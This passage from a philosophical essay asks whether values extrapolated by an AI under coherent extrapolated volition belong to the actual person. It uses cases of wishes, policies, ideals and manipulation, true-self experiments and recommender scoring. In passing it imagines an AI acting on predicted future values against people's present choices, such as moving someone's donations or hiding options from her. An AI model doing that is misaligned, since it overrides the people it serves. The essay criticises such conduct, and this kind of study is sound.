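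Each of Fred's five changes is a short-distance extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense, because Fred would readily agree to it once someone explained it. Together they cover a longer distance, since today's Fred could understand all five in an evening and still be appalled by the result. An AI that measured distance only by how hard the result was to explain would underestimate how far it was from Fred's present values. Yudkowsky's caution about acting on distant results would still help. It might allow the AI to stop someone from burning the strangers' grain, but not to take the bowl from Fred's son.

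Self-ratification is too easy to pass to be a good test. One proposed alternative is to idealize people in small steps, with the person at each step ratifying the next. A person who is safer and better rested can probably choose the next improvement better than they can now. This is sensible while the improvements are obvious, but at later steps it is harder to tell which changes are improvements. Even an early step can favour one side of a divided person. Ruth would benefit from a quiet month to think, but she might think differently in her studio than at home.

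Making the steps smaller does not help either. Suppose Fred gives his son's hunger ten times the weight of a stranger's son's, and at each step he is willing to reduce that ratio by a tenth. After five steps, the ratio is about 5.9. After 22, it is just below 1, so his son counts for slightly less than the stranger's.

An AI could show today's Fred the whole path before he takes the first step, which no friend could do. He might then repay the traders with a goat and leave the order of meals alone. Seeing the path would give him some protection against drifting into policies he now finds monstrous, but it would also let him reject a good argument just because he disliked its conclusion.

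### Rigid policies and people with few of them

By Bratman's standards, a zealot may have an excellent self-governing policy of never reopening moral questions that his scripture has settled. The policy controls his deliberation, supports its own influence and conflicts with nothing else he has adopted. If extrapolation can make only the changes that his present policies permit, it can't alter the values it was most likely to improve.

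Bratman can loosen the test a little, because he thinks present evaluations normally override old plans. If the law student found conclusive reasons to switch to tort law, it would be stubborn to carry on with criminal law. But an AI then has to distinguish her from the diner who wants a second glass, since both now prefer something other than what they had planned. Regret helped to distinguish the diner's case, but it helps less with Fred, whose standards shift at every step.

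Millgram's deeper objection is that, on views like Bratman's, people who are wrong "all the way down" about what counts as a reason can't properly face up to it by deciding on a new way of handling their situation. He also rejects the ideal of a unified agent that these views rely on. He thinks human beings specialize intensely in one thing and later in another, so they live their lives in segments. For example, a dancer who retires at 35 and becomes a judge has to learn what counts as a good reason in court, and she could have learned little of this from what she cared about on stage. Her new standards may come to be as fully her own as the old ones, whether or not any policy she had as a dancer permitted them.

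Other people may have too few policies for the test to work. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, argues that someone can act autonomously without self-governing policies. Huckleberry Finn is a good example, since his only relevant resolution is to turn Jim in, and he breaks it. Bratman allows for "quasi-policies", such as an ideal of good citizenship, which can give weight to desires without being intentions. Jaworska's account of caring extends his strategy to small children and people with Alzheimer's disease. These additions make the account more plausible, but they make it harder for an AI to tell which changes a person's attitudes permit, because ideals and cares don't usually include rules for revising them.

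People may also change their values without revising a policy. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticizes Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning, an account of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. It disputes his claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns a person's attention from ends to means. If people keep learning what to aim for as they pursue their aims, a cook might come to care about feeding people well through years of small satisfactions and disappointments, without adopting that aim at any particular moment.

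Millgram also doubts that people care very much about governing themselves. In his review he points to the popularity of romance novels and thrillers, in which uncontrollable passions or sudden events sweep people away. He adds that people have children and take jobs under capricious employers, which makes planning harder. He probably overstates the case, because having a child can be the most deliberate thing a person ever does. But he has a point about spontaneity. If a woman likes to leave her life unplanned, an AI that counted only orderly revisions of her policies as hers would misrepresent her.

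### Whether ties over time confer authority

Bratman's answer to the regress depends on a connection between being the same person over time and having a standpoint now. Christopher Franklin thinks there is no such connection. An unwilling addict's desire for cocaine also creates Lockean ties between different times in his life, yet he doesn't identify with that desire.

A defender of Bratman could reply that a craving lacks the cross-references that make intentions special. But an addict usually also has plans for satisfying the craving. He puts money aside, keeps in touch with a dealer and arranges his week around both. These plans refer to one another and organize his days, perhaps better than his resolution to stop does. Bratman can exclude them by pointing to the addict's policy of giving the craving no weight. However, the cross-references were supposed to explain why that policy has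 more authority than the craving, so Bratman would need another explanation.

Franklin also describes Kevin, who is conflicted about how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that it would be best to devote it to his family, and decides to do so. Franklin thinks this decision can be fully Kevin's even if he had no settled policy behind it. Many important changes in people's values are like this. A test that required an earlier policy to permit each change would count a conversion as alien to the convert, unless he already had a policy of being open to conversion.

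Nefsky and Tenenbaum question why links between past and present should need any special authority. If you decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, and at noon you simply eat it, you may seem to be obeying your earlier self. Some philosophers answer that the decision gives you a new reason, or puts you under a rational requirement, to follow through. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that pressure can be coercive even when it works through someone's reasoning, as a robber's threat does. They think there is no puzzle to solve, because you are the same agent at both times, acting on your own freely formed intention.

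This is convincing in the lunch case, and it suggests that Bratman may require more structure than ordinary self-government needs. But it relies on someone having formed the intention, and when an AI extrapolates Fred's values, the actual Fred hasn't formed any of the new ones.

### Policies that nobody has adopted

An AI often won't need to predict a new policy. If Fred already has a policy of repaying people who help his children, but doesn't know that the traders helped them, then his actual policy and that fact are enough to show that he owes the traders something. This is much like correcting his guess about the diamond.

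Predicting a new commitment is different. Suppose the AI knows that Ruth would adopt a policy of putting her daughter first if she thought about it for another year. Until she adopts it, that policy doesn't settle anything for her or shape her decisions, so it lacks the role that gives policies their authority on Bratman's account. The problem is less serious for Watson, because the judgment Ruth would reach next year might already be correct about the choices she faces today. But if both lives are equally open to her, there may be no fact for the AI to get right except what she would do.

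A sufficiently detailed model of Ruth might adopt the policy and live by it for ten simulated years. We could then say the policy belonged to the modelled Ruth. But the actual Ruth wouldn't remember adopting it, and none of her later decisions would carry it out, so the ties that matter to Bratman would connect the policy to the modelled Ruth's life, not the actual Ruth's.

Ruth could give authority to the prediction through a policy she has now. She might ask the AI to act on whatever she would decide after a month's thought, much as people appoint a relative to make medical decisions for them. The AI would then be following her actual policy, though that policy may not extend to what she would decide after forty years of thought. The AI could also tell her before Friday's deadline what it expects her to decide about the residency, and let her accept or refuse the place herself.

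## Whether people own the selves they wish they were

The wish clause lets Fred's wish to be free of hatred change which version of his values an AI consults, so it matters whether the wish is his own. The phrase "the people we wished we were" covers that wish whether he has tried to live by it for decades or had it only once, at a funeral.

### Four wishes

Every summer for twenty years, Colin has wished he were the kind of man who gets up at five to swim in the sea. He has never set an alarm for it, and he would be annoyed if a friend woke him.

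Joan, a young lawyer, wishes she were ruthless because the partners at her firm admire ruthlessness. If they admired patience, she would wish she were patient.

Walter wishes he were a more patient father. He leaves his phone in the kitchen at bedtime, lets his son take ten minutes to put on his shoes, and apologizes after he shouts.

Edith goes to a weekly class on string quartets. She is bored for much of it, but people she respects love this music, and once or twice she has heard something in it that she would like to understand. She wishes she loved quartets, but can't yet say what she would gain from loving them.

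| Whose wish | Frankfurt | Watson | Bratman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin's | Not his own. He doesn't want a desire to swim to get him out of bed | Not his own. He admires early swimmers but judges the sleep better worth having | Not his own. He has no policy about it |
| Joan's | Her own. She wants ruthlessness to move her | Not her own in itself. She values the partners' respect and sees nothing good in ruthlessness | Not her own. She would adopt the policy only for its rewards |
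| Walter's | His own. He wants patience to move him | His own. He judges patience part of being a good father | His own. He has a policy of giving his hurry little weight |
| Edith's | Her own only if she can side with a love she doesn't have yet | Partly her own. She judges that quartets are probably worth loving | Partly her own. She has a policy of attending, but none of treating the music as a reason |

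Colin's wish could matter in CEV even if it is weak, because the AI extrapolates him before combining his values with other people's. By then, the wish could already have made the extrapolated Colin an early swimmer, with a swimmer's opinions about beaches and sewage.

An AI that used only Frankfurt's test would try to work out what a ruthless Joan would want, although the actual Joan, like Stump's Verkhovensky, only wants other people's approval. Watson's and Bratman's accounts handle her case better. None of the three accounts fits Edith's case well, even though her wish is the most like the one coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on, because nobody knows in detail what a wiser version of themselves would care about.

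### Acting the part

Walter isn't patient yet, so it is a little puzzling how his ideal of patience can affect what he does. In "Motivation by Ideal", Velleman argues that people act out their ideals, much as children play a part. He doubts that people usually follow an ideal by wanting to resemble it and working out how.

Velleman's first example is his own Tae Kwon Do class, where for years he regularly kicked his wife, who wore a foam helmet, in the head. He was there for exercise and fun, but neither motive explains how hard he fought her. He thinks he had a reserve of aggression that he could have turned on almost anything, and that imagining himself under attack gave it a direction.

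His second example is a colleague who studied rational choice and couldn't find a rational way to stop smoking. The long-run harms outweighed the benefits, but the next cigarette was always worth having, since he could give up after it. He succeeded by not thinking of himself as a smoker, which was false at first. Velleman suggests that he pretended to have no craving and got carried away with the pretence. A smoker who refuses a cigarette faces withdrawal, while a non-smoker is just carrying on as usual, so the colleague could treat his twinges as irritations with no particular meaning. His story about who he was solved a problem similar to the one Bratman's diner solves with a rule about wine.

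For Velleman, an ideal is an image of someone else, or a currently untrue image of oneself, that one can get carried away with enacting. Colin has such an image but never enacts it.

The pretence also has to draw on a real motive. Some of Velleman's fellow students had so little aggression that their threatening yells sounded like peeps. Similarly, he thinks, someone who emulates a generous person has to draw on whatever tenderness they already have, and may gradually become generous by acting the part. Anthony, the sociopath who wishes he wanted to help people, may have very little tenderness to draw on. An AI that modelled a generous Anthony might have to invent the motive, and then it would be hard to call that motive his.

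Ideals also leave out parts of the person. Velleman was enacting a fight to the death, and his regard for his wife was not part of that story, but it still kept him from going too far. An AI that took the imagined fighter as his ideal self would conclude that he wanted to kill her. Walter's picture of a patient father probably leaves out the impatience that gets his son to school on time.

### Ideals that people have stopped noticing

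Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, holds that to internalize an ideal is to endorse a way of being and to assume that it really is a good way to be. A woman committed to being a good enough daughter sees her mother's illness as a reason to make sure her mother gets good care, and as requiring some real effort from herself. She usually thinks about her mother, not the ideal, and may not know that she has it. If she has to remind herself what a good daughter would do, she probably hasn't fully internalized the ideal.

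This creates a problem for the wish clause. If we ask people who they wish they were, they will tend to mention ideals they don't yet live up to. Walter mentions patience because he lacks it. He may never think to mention honesty, which has shaped what he notices and how he speaks since he was a boy. An AI that made him more patient would have to take care to preserve his honesty, because his wish doesn't cover it.

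As Buss points out, an ideal includes a claim about what is good, so an AI also has a reason to correct Walter's beliefs before it changes his character. Walter wants to be patient because he thinks patience is good in a father. If he learned that the endless patience he imagines makes small children anxious, he would have a reason of his own to want something else. Joan would change her ideal only if she learned something new about the partners.

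The idealizing subjectivist can't use this correction so freely. If the AI uses Walter's ideal of patience to construct the idealized Walter, the ideal helps shape the person who is supposed to judge it. And Buss allows that someone could have the ideal of being a good enough hit woman, so assuming that a way of being is good doesn't make it good.

### Whether someone else can finish Edith's work

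Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people like Edith, who are trying to acquire a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Edith doesn't yet care about quartets, so she can't justify the effort by what she cares about now. If she succeeds, she will later be able to say what she was after. In Callard's view, the later self completes what the earlier self began, so it is a mistake to judge the project only by the standards Edith started with.

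This supports the wish clause better than any of the three accounts of identification, because it explains how a value that someone neither has nor understands can already be partly theirs. Fred's wish may be of this kind. He has hated Steve for so long that he can't know what he would see in other people without the hatred, but he may still be trying to see it.

But on Callard's account, people acquire such values through their own work. Edith listens, hears nothing in the music, listens again and lets her teacher correct her. If a surgeon gave her the love of quartets overnight, she would have what she wished for without having learned to hear anything in them. An AI that predicts the result and acts on it is in a similar position to the surgeon. It could model an Edith who does all the listening, but then the modelled Edith would have done the work rather than Edith herself, just as it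 was the modelled Ruth who adopted the policy.

So I think Callard's account is a better argument for helping Edith than for serving the woman she might become. An AI could find her a better teacher or stop the class from closing. She should decide whether to carry on, since some aspirations turn out to be naive or not worth the sacrifice, as Justin White notes in *Backsliding and Bad Faith* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023).

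White's main example is Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologizing when she isn't wrong but keeps doing it. He distinguishes how she thinks of herself from the outlook that shapes how she sees situations. She now values standing her ground, but tense situations still seem to her to call for an apology. White thinks her self-conception and her outlook are both part of who she is. But people in denial also say "That's not who I really am", and mean only that they want to be forgiven. Since an aspirant and someone in denial would state the same wish, an AI would have to tell them apart by whether they take responsibility for their lapses and work to have fewer of them.

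### Which self people call the true one

Most readers side with Fred's wish against his hatred. They may do so because hatred is bad, and would side against it whatever Fred wished. Knobe (2024) argues this with two cases in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*. In the first, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In the second, heroin revolts her, but her friends all use it and she wishes she could join in. Few people feel that her revulsion is alien to her, though she rejects it just as she rejected the craving.

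The evidence for this comes from a series of experiments. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate, and sometimes does. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, he lives in a very racist culture and shares its views, but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally. In both stories, Jim wishes he could stop feeling drawn to act against his beliefs.

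Participants rated how far they agreed that Jim's true self was drawing him towards the thing he rejected, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.07 when he rejected equality and 5.63 when he rejected discrimination, about 0.8 standard deviations apart. When they rated whether he actually valued what he was drawn to, the averages were 4.41 and 6.63, about 1.1 standard deviations apart. They rated Jim's conscious beliefs and his feelings almost the same in both stories, so they hadn't simply assumed that the racist Jim was less sincere.

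Both true-self averages are fairly near the middle of the scale, so participants were hardly certain. The experiment also had no version in which Jim was content with his urge, so we can't tell how much his wish affected their judgments of his true self, though it clearly didn't decide them.

Decisions didn't settle the question either. In another of Newman and colleagues' experiments, 139 adults read about a criminal who decides on one course and then does the opposite. In one pair of stories, a hired killer either resolves to quit but kills again for the money, or resolves to carry on but quits because killing feels wrong. Participants rated the man's weakness of will at 5.73 out of 9 when he had decided to give up crime but didn't, and at only 2.74 when he had decided to continue but stopped. Bratman would presumably say both men departed from their plans.

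Newman and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe about a man whose considered view of homosexuality conflicts with his feelings. Liberal participants tended to see that view as part of his true self when it was favorable to homosexuality, and conservatives when it was unfavorable.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, recruited 803 Americans to repeat two other studies from that earlier paper. These studies bear less directly on the wish clause because they concern people who have changed, not people who reject a desire. In the first study, participants said whether each change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self" learned from others. The table gives the effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for.

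| What the study tested | Original sample | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, choice between true and surface self | 130 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good or bad change, rating scale | 130 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 201 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

People do tend to credit the true self with good changes more than bad ones, but not always. On average, participants credited it with 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones, which is still more than half. The gap was wide for alcoholism, where about 65% credited the true self with a change for the better and 35% with a change for the worse. The pattern reversed for a boss, where about 44% credited it with a change for the better and 59% with a change for the worse. Perhaps people readily believe that a bad boss's true self is bad.

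Politics mattered more than in the original study. On a nine-point scale of whether a true self had emerged, liberals rated changes towards liberal values 6.11 and changes towards conservative values 4.89. Conservatives rated the same changes 5.57 and 6.63, respectively.

### The gentle Fred who wishes he could hate

We can try the same reversal on Yudkowsky's story. Suppose Fred is gentle and has decided to spare Steve. He hopes to grow into a warrior who pities nobody, and this hope will deepen over the years, even after he learns that such warriors are a myth. If he had less pity, he would be ashamed of having let Steve live. This Fred has counterparts to the first Fred's wish, expected growth and later horror, but I doubt many people would say he really wants to kill Steve. Anyone who accepts the wish clause for the first Fred and refuses it for the second is relying on their own view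 of hatred and pity.

Yudkowsky could accept both verdicts. He refuses to bias the extrapolation towards compassion, because it is human beings who judge compassion better than hatred, and he wants the extrapolation to start from their ability to make that judgment. Accepting both verdicts would be consistent, though it would give up much of what made the original story persuasive.

A defender of the wish clause can also answer that the experiments measure how people use the words "true self", and that people may use them badly. Knobe thinks the habit extends well beyond persons. For example, readers who find one valuable idea in a rambling academic paper will say that the paper is really about that idea. If the habit is that general, it doesn't tell us much about ownership. I think this is a good reply, but a defender who makes it can no longer count our sympathy with Fred or the unwilling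 addict as evidence. They have to argue that a wish about one's own motives has authority over those motives, and Watson's objection to that argument remains unanswered.

Knobe offers a helpful case in which neither desire is morally better. A student keeps staying up at night to read about one subject but concludes, whenever she thinks about it, that she should study another. He says most people consider her desire for the first subject part of her true self, though he cites no study. If he is right, this counts more against Frankfurt's view than against the general idea that reflection has a role. Her late nights are good evidence of what she cares about, and Watson later accepted that people can embrace something without judging it best.

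### Ideals imagined from a distance

Even sincere wishes may be a poor guide if people form them in the abstract. The LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* gives the example of a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Knowing their ideologies would tell us very little about whether they are rude or kind to their neighbours, more about how they vote, and most about how they would redesign the universe. The post argues that nearly everyone's ideal universe would be hell for the others. It expects this abstract thinking, which it calls "far mode", to dominate the people we wished we were, so extrapolating people would make their values diverge. It argues that it would be better to find what people's present volitions have in common and extrapolate that.

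People can disagree about ideals that are completely their own, as the Marxist and the libertarian may. It is more troubling that one person's ideal for the universe may have little to do with how he lives. Watson's test is particularly exposed to this problem because it relies on what people would say about the good life in a cool moment, which invites abstract thinking. Bratman's policies have at least been tested somewhat in everyday life.

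A commenter who writes as one of the proposal's designers replies that the AI would model people as anticipating what the AI itself anticipates, in particular and concrete situations. The Marxist would then consider what a Thursday in his utopia was like, and not just the idea of it. The commenter admits that the issue wasn't explicitly formulated when CEV was first proposed, and is unsure how to balance what people decide in words against their urges. The reply seems right about many utopias, which people would stop wanting if they knew them in detail. But some people would still want theirs after seeing what every day in it was like, and it would be hard to deny that the ideal was their own.

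### If few people wish to be better

Yudkowsky himself raises another worry about content, that only a few people may wish to be better strongly enough for the extrapolation to get past their nastier side. He thinks it unlikely that most people have no such yearning, but adds that he is relying on intuition and that this is worthless reasoning.

The true-self experiments give some reason to distrust the intuition. Newman and colleagues showed 161 adults stories about people who were thoroughly satisfied with their lives. Some lived well, such as a nurse who helps her patients, and others badly, such as a nurse who poisons them. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether the person felt very differently deep down. The average was 3.93 for the good lives and 5.35 for the bad ones, although the stories gave no sign of hidden regret. If we tend to see a better self in people who are content to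 live badly, we will probably overestimate how many people wish they were better.

The clause has no effect on someone who really has no such wish. That is no loss when the person is a kind woman who has never wanted to be different. The poisoner might still change if she knew more, or if she had grown up among people who cared about her. If she still didn't change, her cruelty could be her own on all three accounts. Joan's case is worse, because her wish would make the extrapolated Joan harder than the real one.

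Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20% of people care about being nice, and the other 80% might vote to exclude that minority from the process or to make sure they grew up selfish too. He won't adjust CEV to rule this out, since a designer who did would have stopped asking what people want. But the programmers may refuse to run it, and he suggests they could instead extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would allow about three attempts, because anyone who tried sixteen to find a result they liked would have chosen the result themselves. Any of these alternatives might well produce a kinder future than the 80% would, but the programmers couldn't claim to be carrying out those people's own wishes, since nobody is the generic human and the 80% never wished for the push towards altruism.

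## Endorsement produced by manipulation or by the extrapolation itself

Yudkowsky's fallback for a world where few people wish to be better includes an initial push towards altruism. People who received this push would probably be glad of it. They would want kindness to move them, judge it worthwhile and adopt policies that favoured it, so they would own their kindness on Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's accounts.

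The three accounts agree here because they look mainly at how a person's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups them for this reason, and notes that on a strict version of such accounts, the origin of someone's higher-order attitudes makes no difference to whether she governs herself. Anyone who could install a desire together with the attitude that supports it would therefore seem to make that desire the person's own. Adding further levels wouldn't help, because higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination, as *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun 1999) argues.

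### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele gave the best-known example of endorsement produced by manipulation in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth, an equally gifted colleague, has other interests and works less. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same ranking of values. Afterward Beth is eager to work, and when she reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, she endorses it completely.

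Both women now want to be moved by their desire to work, judge the work worth doing, and have a policy of putting it first. Bratman could object that Beth's policy hasn't yet organized any of her life on the first morning. But after a year of writing, it will connect her days much as Ann's policy connects hers.

Most people still feel that Ann's devotion is her own in a way that Beth's isn't. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, thinks that only their histories can explain this, since the two women needn't differ internally in any relevant way. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) distinguishes brainwashing like Beth's from ordinary manipulation, which relies on deceiving people or playing on their emotions. Beth's brainwashers replaced her judgment, while a liar still has to rely on his victim's.

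### If origins don't matter

Frankfurt accepts that a manipulator can give someone a whole new character, and he holds the manipulated person morally responsible for what they do with it. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) quotes and defends a passage in which Frankfurt says that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether these are natural forces or another person's designs.

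This view has consequences that are hard to accept. In a later case of Mele's, psychologists give a sweet-natured woman the values of a cruel man while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, has no reservations about it, and does it. Cyr argues that even she acts freely to some degree, because everyone's first free actions come from a character they didn't choose as a small child. If that ruled out freedom, nobody could ever begin to be free. Cyr allows, though, that the woman is less free than someone who shaped her own character.

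Cyr also discusses Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which a man receives a neural implant based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Software lets him set how much he enjoys food, music and other people, and he uses it to fall in love with a customer at the bookshop where he works. He worries that his love is artificial, but later reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors are in his head too. The customer is untroubled at first, but leaves him the next day because she doesn't want a relationship with 4,000 dead men.

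Frankfurt's reply is fairly persuasive about people who actually exist. If Beth has lived as a devoted philosopher for ten years, a friend who wants to help her should probably lend her books, whatever the dean did, because nobody with the old Beth's values is left to be helped. In extrapolation, the original person is still there. If an AI works out that some procedure would turn Beth into a second Ann, Frankfurt's reply implies that the resulting philosopher would own her devotion, but not that the actual, unchanged Beth owns it too.

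### Conditions on a value's history

Mele adds a condition about how a person acquired a value. As Weimer describes it, a value isn't authentically hers if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and has left her unable to get rid of it. These capacities include assessing her values rationally and revising them.

A value can be a person's own even if they can't shed it. Martin Luther supposedly told his judges that he could do no other, yet his convictions still seem to be his own. Bypassing may not disqualify a value either. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter (2020) imagines a man whose brain implant gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. If he can easily drop these beliefs, and keeps them after checking that the implant is reliable, the implant no longer seems to compel him. Beth might similarly keep her devotion to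 philosophy after seriously considering whether to give it up.

Mele makes two exceptions. The bypassing doesn't count against a value if the person arranged it herself. It also doesn't count if she has, or once had, attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, unless she can't shed those attitudes and they came from earlier bypassing that she didn't ask for.

The exception for supporting attitudes fits the wish clause. If a surgeon removed Fred's hatred overnight, the operation would bypass his judgment, but he has long wished to be gentle, so his new gentleness could still be his own. An implanted love of stamps would have no such earlier wish to support it. Under the exception, Edith could also own a love of quartets that a surgeon gave her, though she could not on Callard's account.

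People who ask an AI to extrapolate them have arranged the change, but that may not be enough to bring them under the other exception. Carter describes a man whose surgeons let him choose which beliefs a device will later force on him. In one version he is drunk when he chooses, and in another he is sober but has no information about whether any of the beliefs would be reasonable. He hardly exercises control in either version, and someone who approves of extrapolation without knowing where it leads is in a position rather like the sober man's.

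Childhood is a difficulty for any condition about bypassing. A device implanted at birth wouldn't bypass an infant's capacities, because the infant has none yet. Carter therefore extends the condition to influences that arrive before the capacities do. On its own, this extension would cast doubt on most of what parents teach. But ordinary upbringing doesn't undermine ownership, because adults can usually revise what they learned as children. This also gives Mele a partial answer to Cyr's point about unchosen beginnings.

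Weimer thinks a person also needs continuing control over her values. Suppose someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that the biblical passages he relied on were recent forgeries. If he had been unable to take it in, we might doubt that he still controlled his convictions. An AI could check for this by giving the modelled Fred surprising facts and seeing whether he can respond to them. Fred might fail the check if a hypnotist had convinced him that only stamps matter. Beth might pass, because the brainwashers could leave her ability to reflect intact. Weimer notes that manipulators can make new values so central that the victim judges everything else by them and seldom questions the values themselves.

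### When the judge of the process is its product

John Christman tests autonomy by how the person herself would respond to the way she acquired an attitude. In the original version, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

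Christman later asked whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude if she reflected on it now, knowing roughly how it arose. Quante (2012) discusses this move away from identification in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*. Non-alienation demands less than identification, since a person can fail to approve of a trait without feeling alienated from it.

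In one of Christman's examples, which Carter quotes, a woman has rejected many habits she acquired from someone who abused her as a child. She still loves playing the piano, because she doesn't remember that the same person taught her. If she knew, she would feel alienated from her playing too, so Christman says she isn't autonomous in this respect, even though she enjoys it.

The test works well here because the woman has already turned against the abuser and judges her playing with those attitudes. Beth's attitudes are not independent of her manipulation in this way. If we told her what the dean had done, she might resent the secrecy, but with Ann's values she might also thank him for rescuing her from years of gardening. Weimer objects that a person's present attitudes determine her answer to Christman's question, and Beth's include the ones the brainwashers gave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia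 of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) raises the same worry about manipulated people's reflective judgments in general.

Before the treatment, Beth would have resisted it. But children also resist violin lessons, and letting a person's earlier self veto changes could prevent much of the normal process of growing up. Christman's test therefore also depends on whether the endorser is the actual person or an idealized version of them.

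| Change | Mele's condition | Christman's test, with the earlier self judging | Christman's test, with the later self judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwashers give Beth Ann's values | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |
| A surgeon makes Fred gentle overnight | Passes, because his wish supports it | Probably passes | Passes |
| A surgeon makes Fred love stamps | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |
| Fifty years of education give Fred equal concern for all children | Passes, because he reasons his way there | Fails if he knows where it leads | Passes, although he dislikes the procedure |

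One compromise is to judge the new values by the attitudes the process left unchanged. If the brainwashers changed only how Beth ranks her work, her sense of fairness could still lead her to object to the change. But the more a process changes, the fewer of the person's original attitudes remain to judge it by. CEV could change Fred's desires along with nearly all the attitudes by which he would judge them. The compromise is therefore least useful for extrapolations that change a person the most, which are also the ones that most need checking.

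Christman (1993) concedes in *Defending Historical Autonomy* that irrelevant accidents could affect how someone would respond in an imagined situation. He also concedes that a person might love playing the piano but hate how a crotchety teacher taught it. In Carter's example of an irrelevant accident, a man feels alienated from a perfectly good belief about yesterday's temperature because he learned it from a meteorologist, and a meteorologist treated him badly when he was a child.

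### The egoist novel and the bliss machine

Some influences are harder to identify as tampering than brainwashing is. Suppose Nadia gives a tenth of her income to strangers and learns that a certain novel regularly turns people like her into egoists. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She thinks of reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. An AI that gave her "full information" would have to decide whether this included reading the novel.

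A bliss machine raises the same doubt, though it changes people's values without using words. It stimulates the brain's reward system so strongly that people who spend time in it come to believe that doing so is the highest good. The rewards are the same in kind as those of travel, good food or love. Nadia currently cares more about other things. If she used the machine, she might learn how good these experiences are, or she might develop an addiction that she approved of.

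Once Nadia had changed, she could satisfy Frankfurt's condition in either case. The change produced by the novel would probably also meet Mele's condition, since she reads the novel and thinks about it. The machine is harder to classify because its rewards seem to bypass her judgment, but so does much of what happens when people fall in love.

It might help to ask whether the same method would have worked with any message. If an orator could convince Nadia of anything, we learn very little about what he said from her agreement. But people become attached to their home towns in a similar way, and would have loved another town if they had grown up there. A method that works with just one message can also be manipulative, since a book could exploit a weakness that only its message affects.

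Another sign is whether Nadia could explain the change to her present self. If the novel made her notice that she gives mainly to impress her colleagues, this would trouble her by standards she already has. If she could say only that generosity no longer appealed to her, she might have lost a motive without learning anything against it. This sign isn't decisive, because new parents often can't explain what has changed for them either, and few people regard having a child as tampering.

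An AI could also have the modelled Nadia read an equally powerful novel in praise of generosity, once before the egoist novel and once after it. If she agreed with whichever novel she read last, her final view would depend on the order in which she read them, and we would learn little about her from it. If she became an egoist both times, it would be more plausible that the egoist novel had appealed to something she already cared about. But the bliss machine might pass every such test just because its rewards were stronger.

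### Predicting a change without making it

A defender of extrapolation can reply that the dean changed Beth, whereas an AI that extrapolates changes nobody. It predicts what Nadia would think after reading the novel, while she goes on giving away a tenth of her income. This difference is important because she can treat the prediction as a warning and decide not to read the novel.

The reply fails once the AI acts on its prediction as though it represented what Nadia wants. If the AI moved her donations into her pension because an egoistic Nadia would want this, she would bear the consequences of a conversion she never had. The dean could have done something similar without brainwashing Beth, by working out what she would want after the treatment and cancelling her holidays on that basis. His prediction would give him no better claim to speak for her than brainwashing her would.

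The AI may also help make its prediction come true. If it expected Ruth to become a contented mother, it might tell her about nurseries and never mention residencies. If a model of Fred were detailed enough to have experiences of its own, extrapolation would change someone, though not the actual Fred.

Mele's condition needs adjusting before it can apply to predicted values, because they have no history in the actual person. Nothing has bypassed Nadia's capacities, but she hasn't used them to become an egoist either. The AI would have to examine the history of the modelled Nadia instead. This could exclude simulated brainwashing, but the actual Nadia still wouldn't have done the reflecting, just as the actual Ruth didn't have the modelled Ruth's policy.

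### Systems that shape what people want to want

Many AI systems already influence the people whose preferences they predict. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's account to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and similar platforms. Brown takes authenticity to include both acting on desires that you reflectively endorse and understanding yourself well enough to know which desires those are.

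Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022). The formula adds the probability that a user will like a post, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share, and 4 times the expected time spent on the post. It then subtracts points if the post probably comes from a fake account or contains low-quality news or clickbait.

Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for Harriet. One describes her co-worker's humiliating mistake, and the other is about letting go of a grudge. The system deducts no points from either.

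| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Expected time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The co-worker's mistake | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Letting go of a grudge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.95 |

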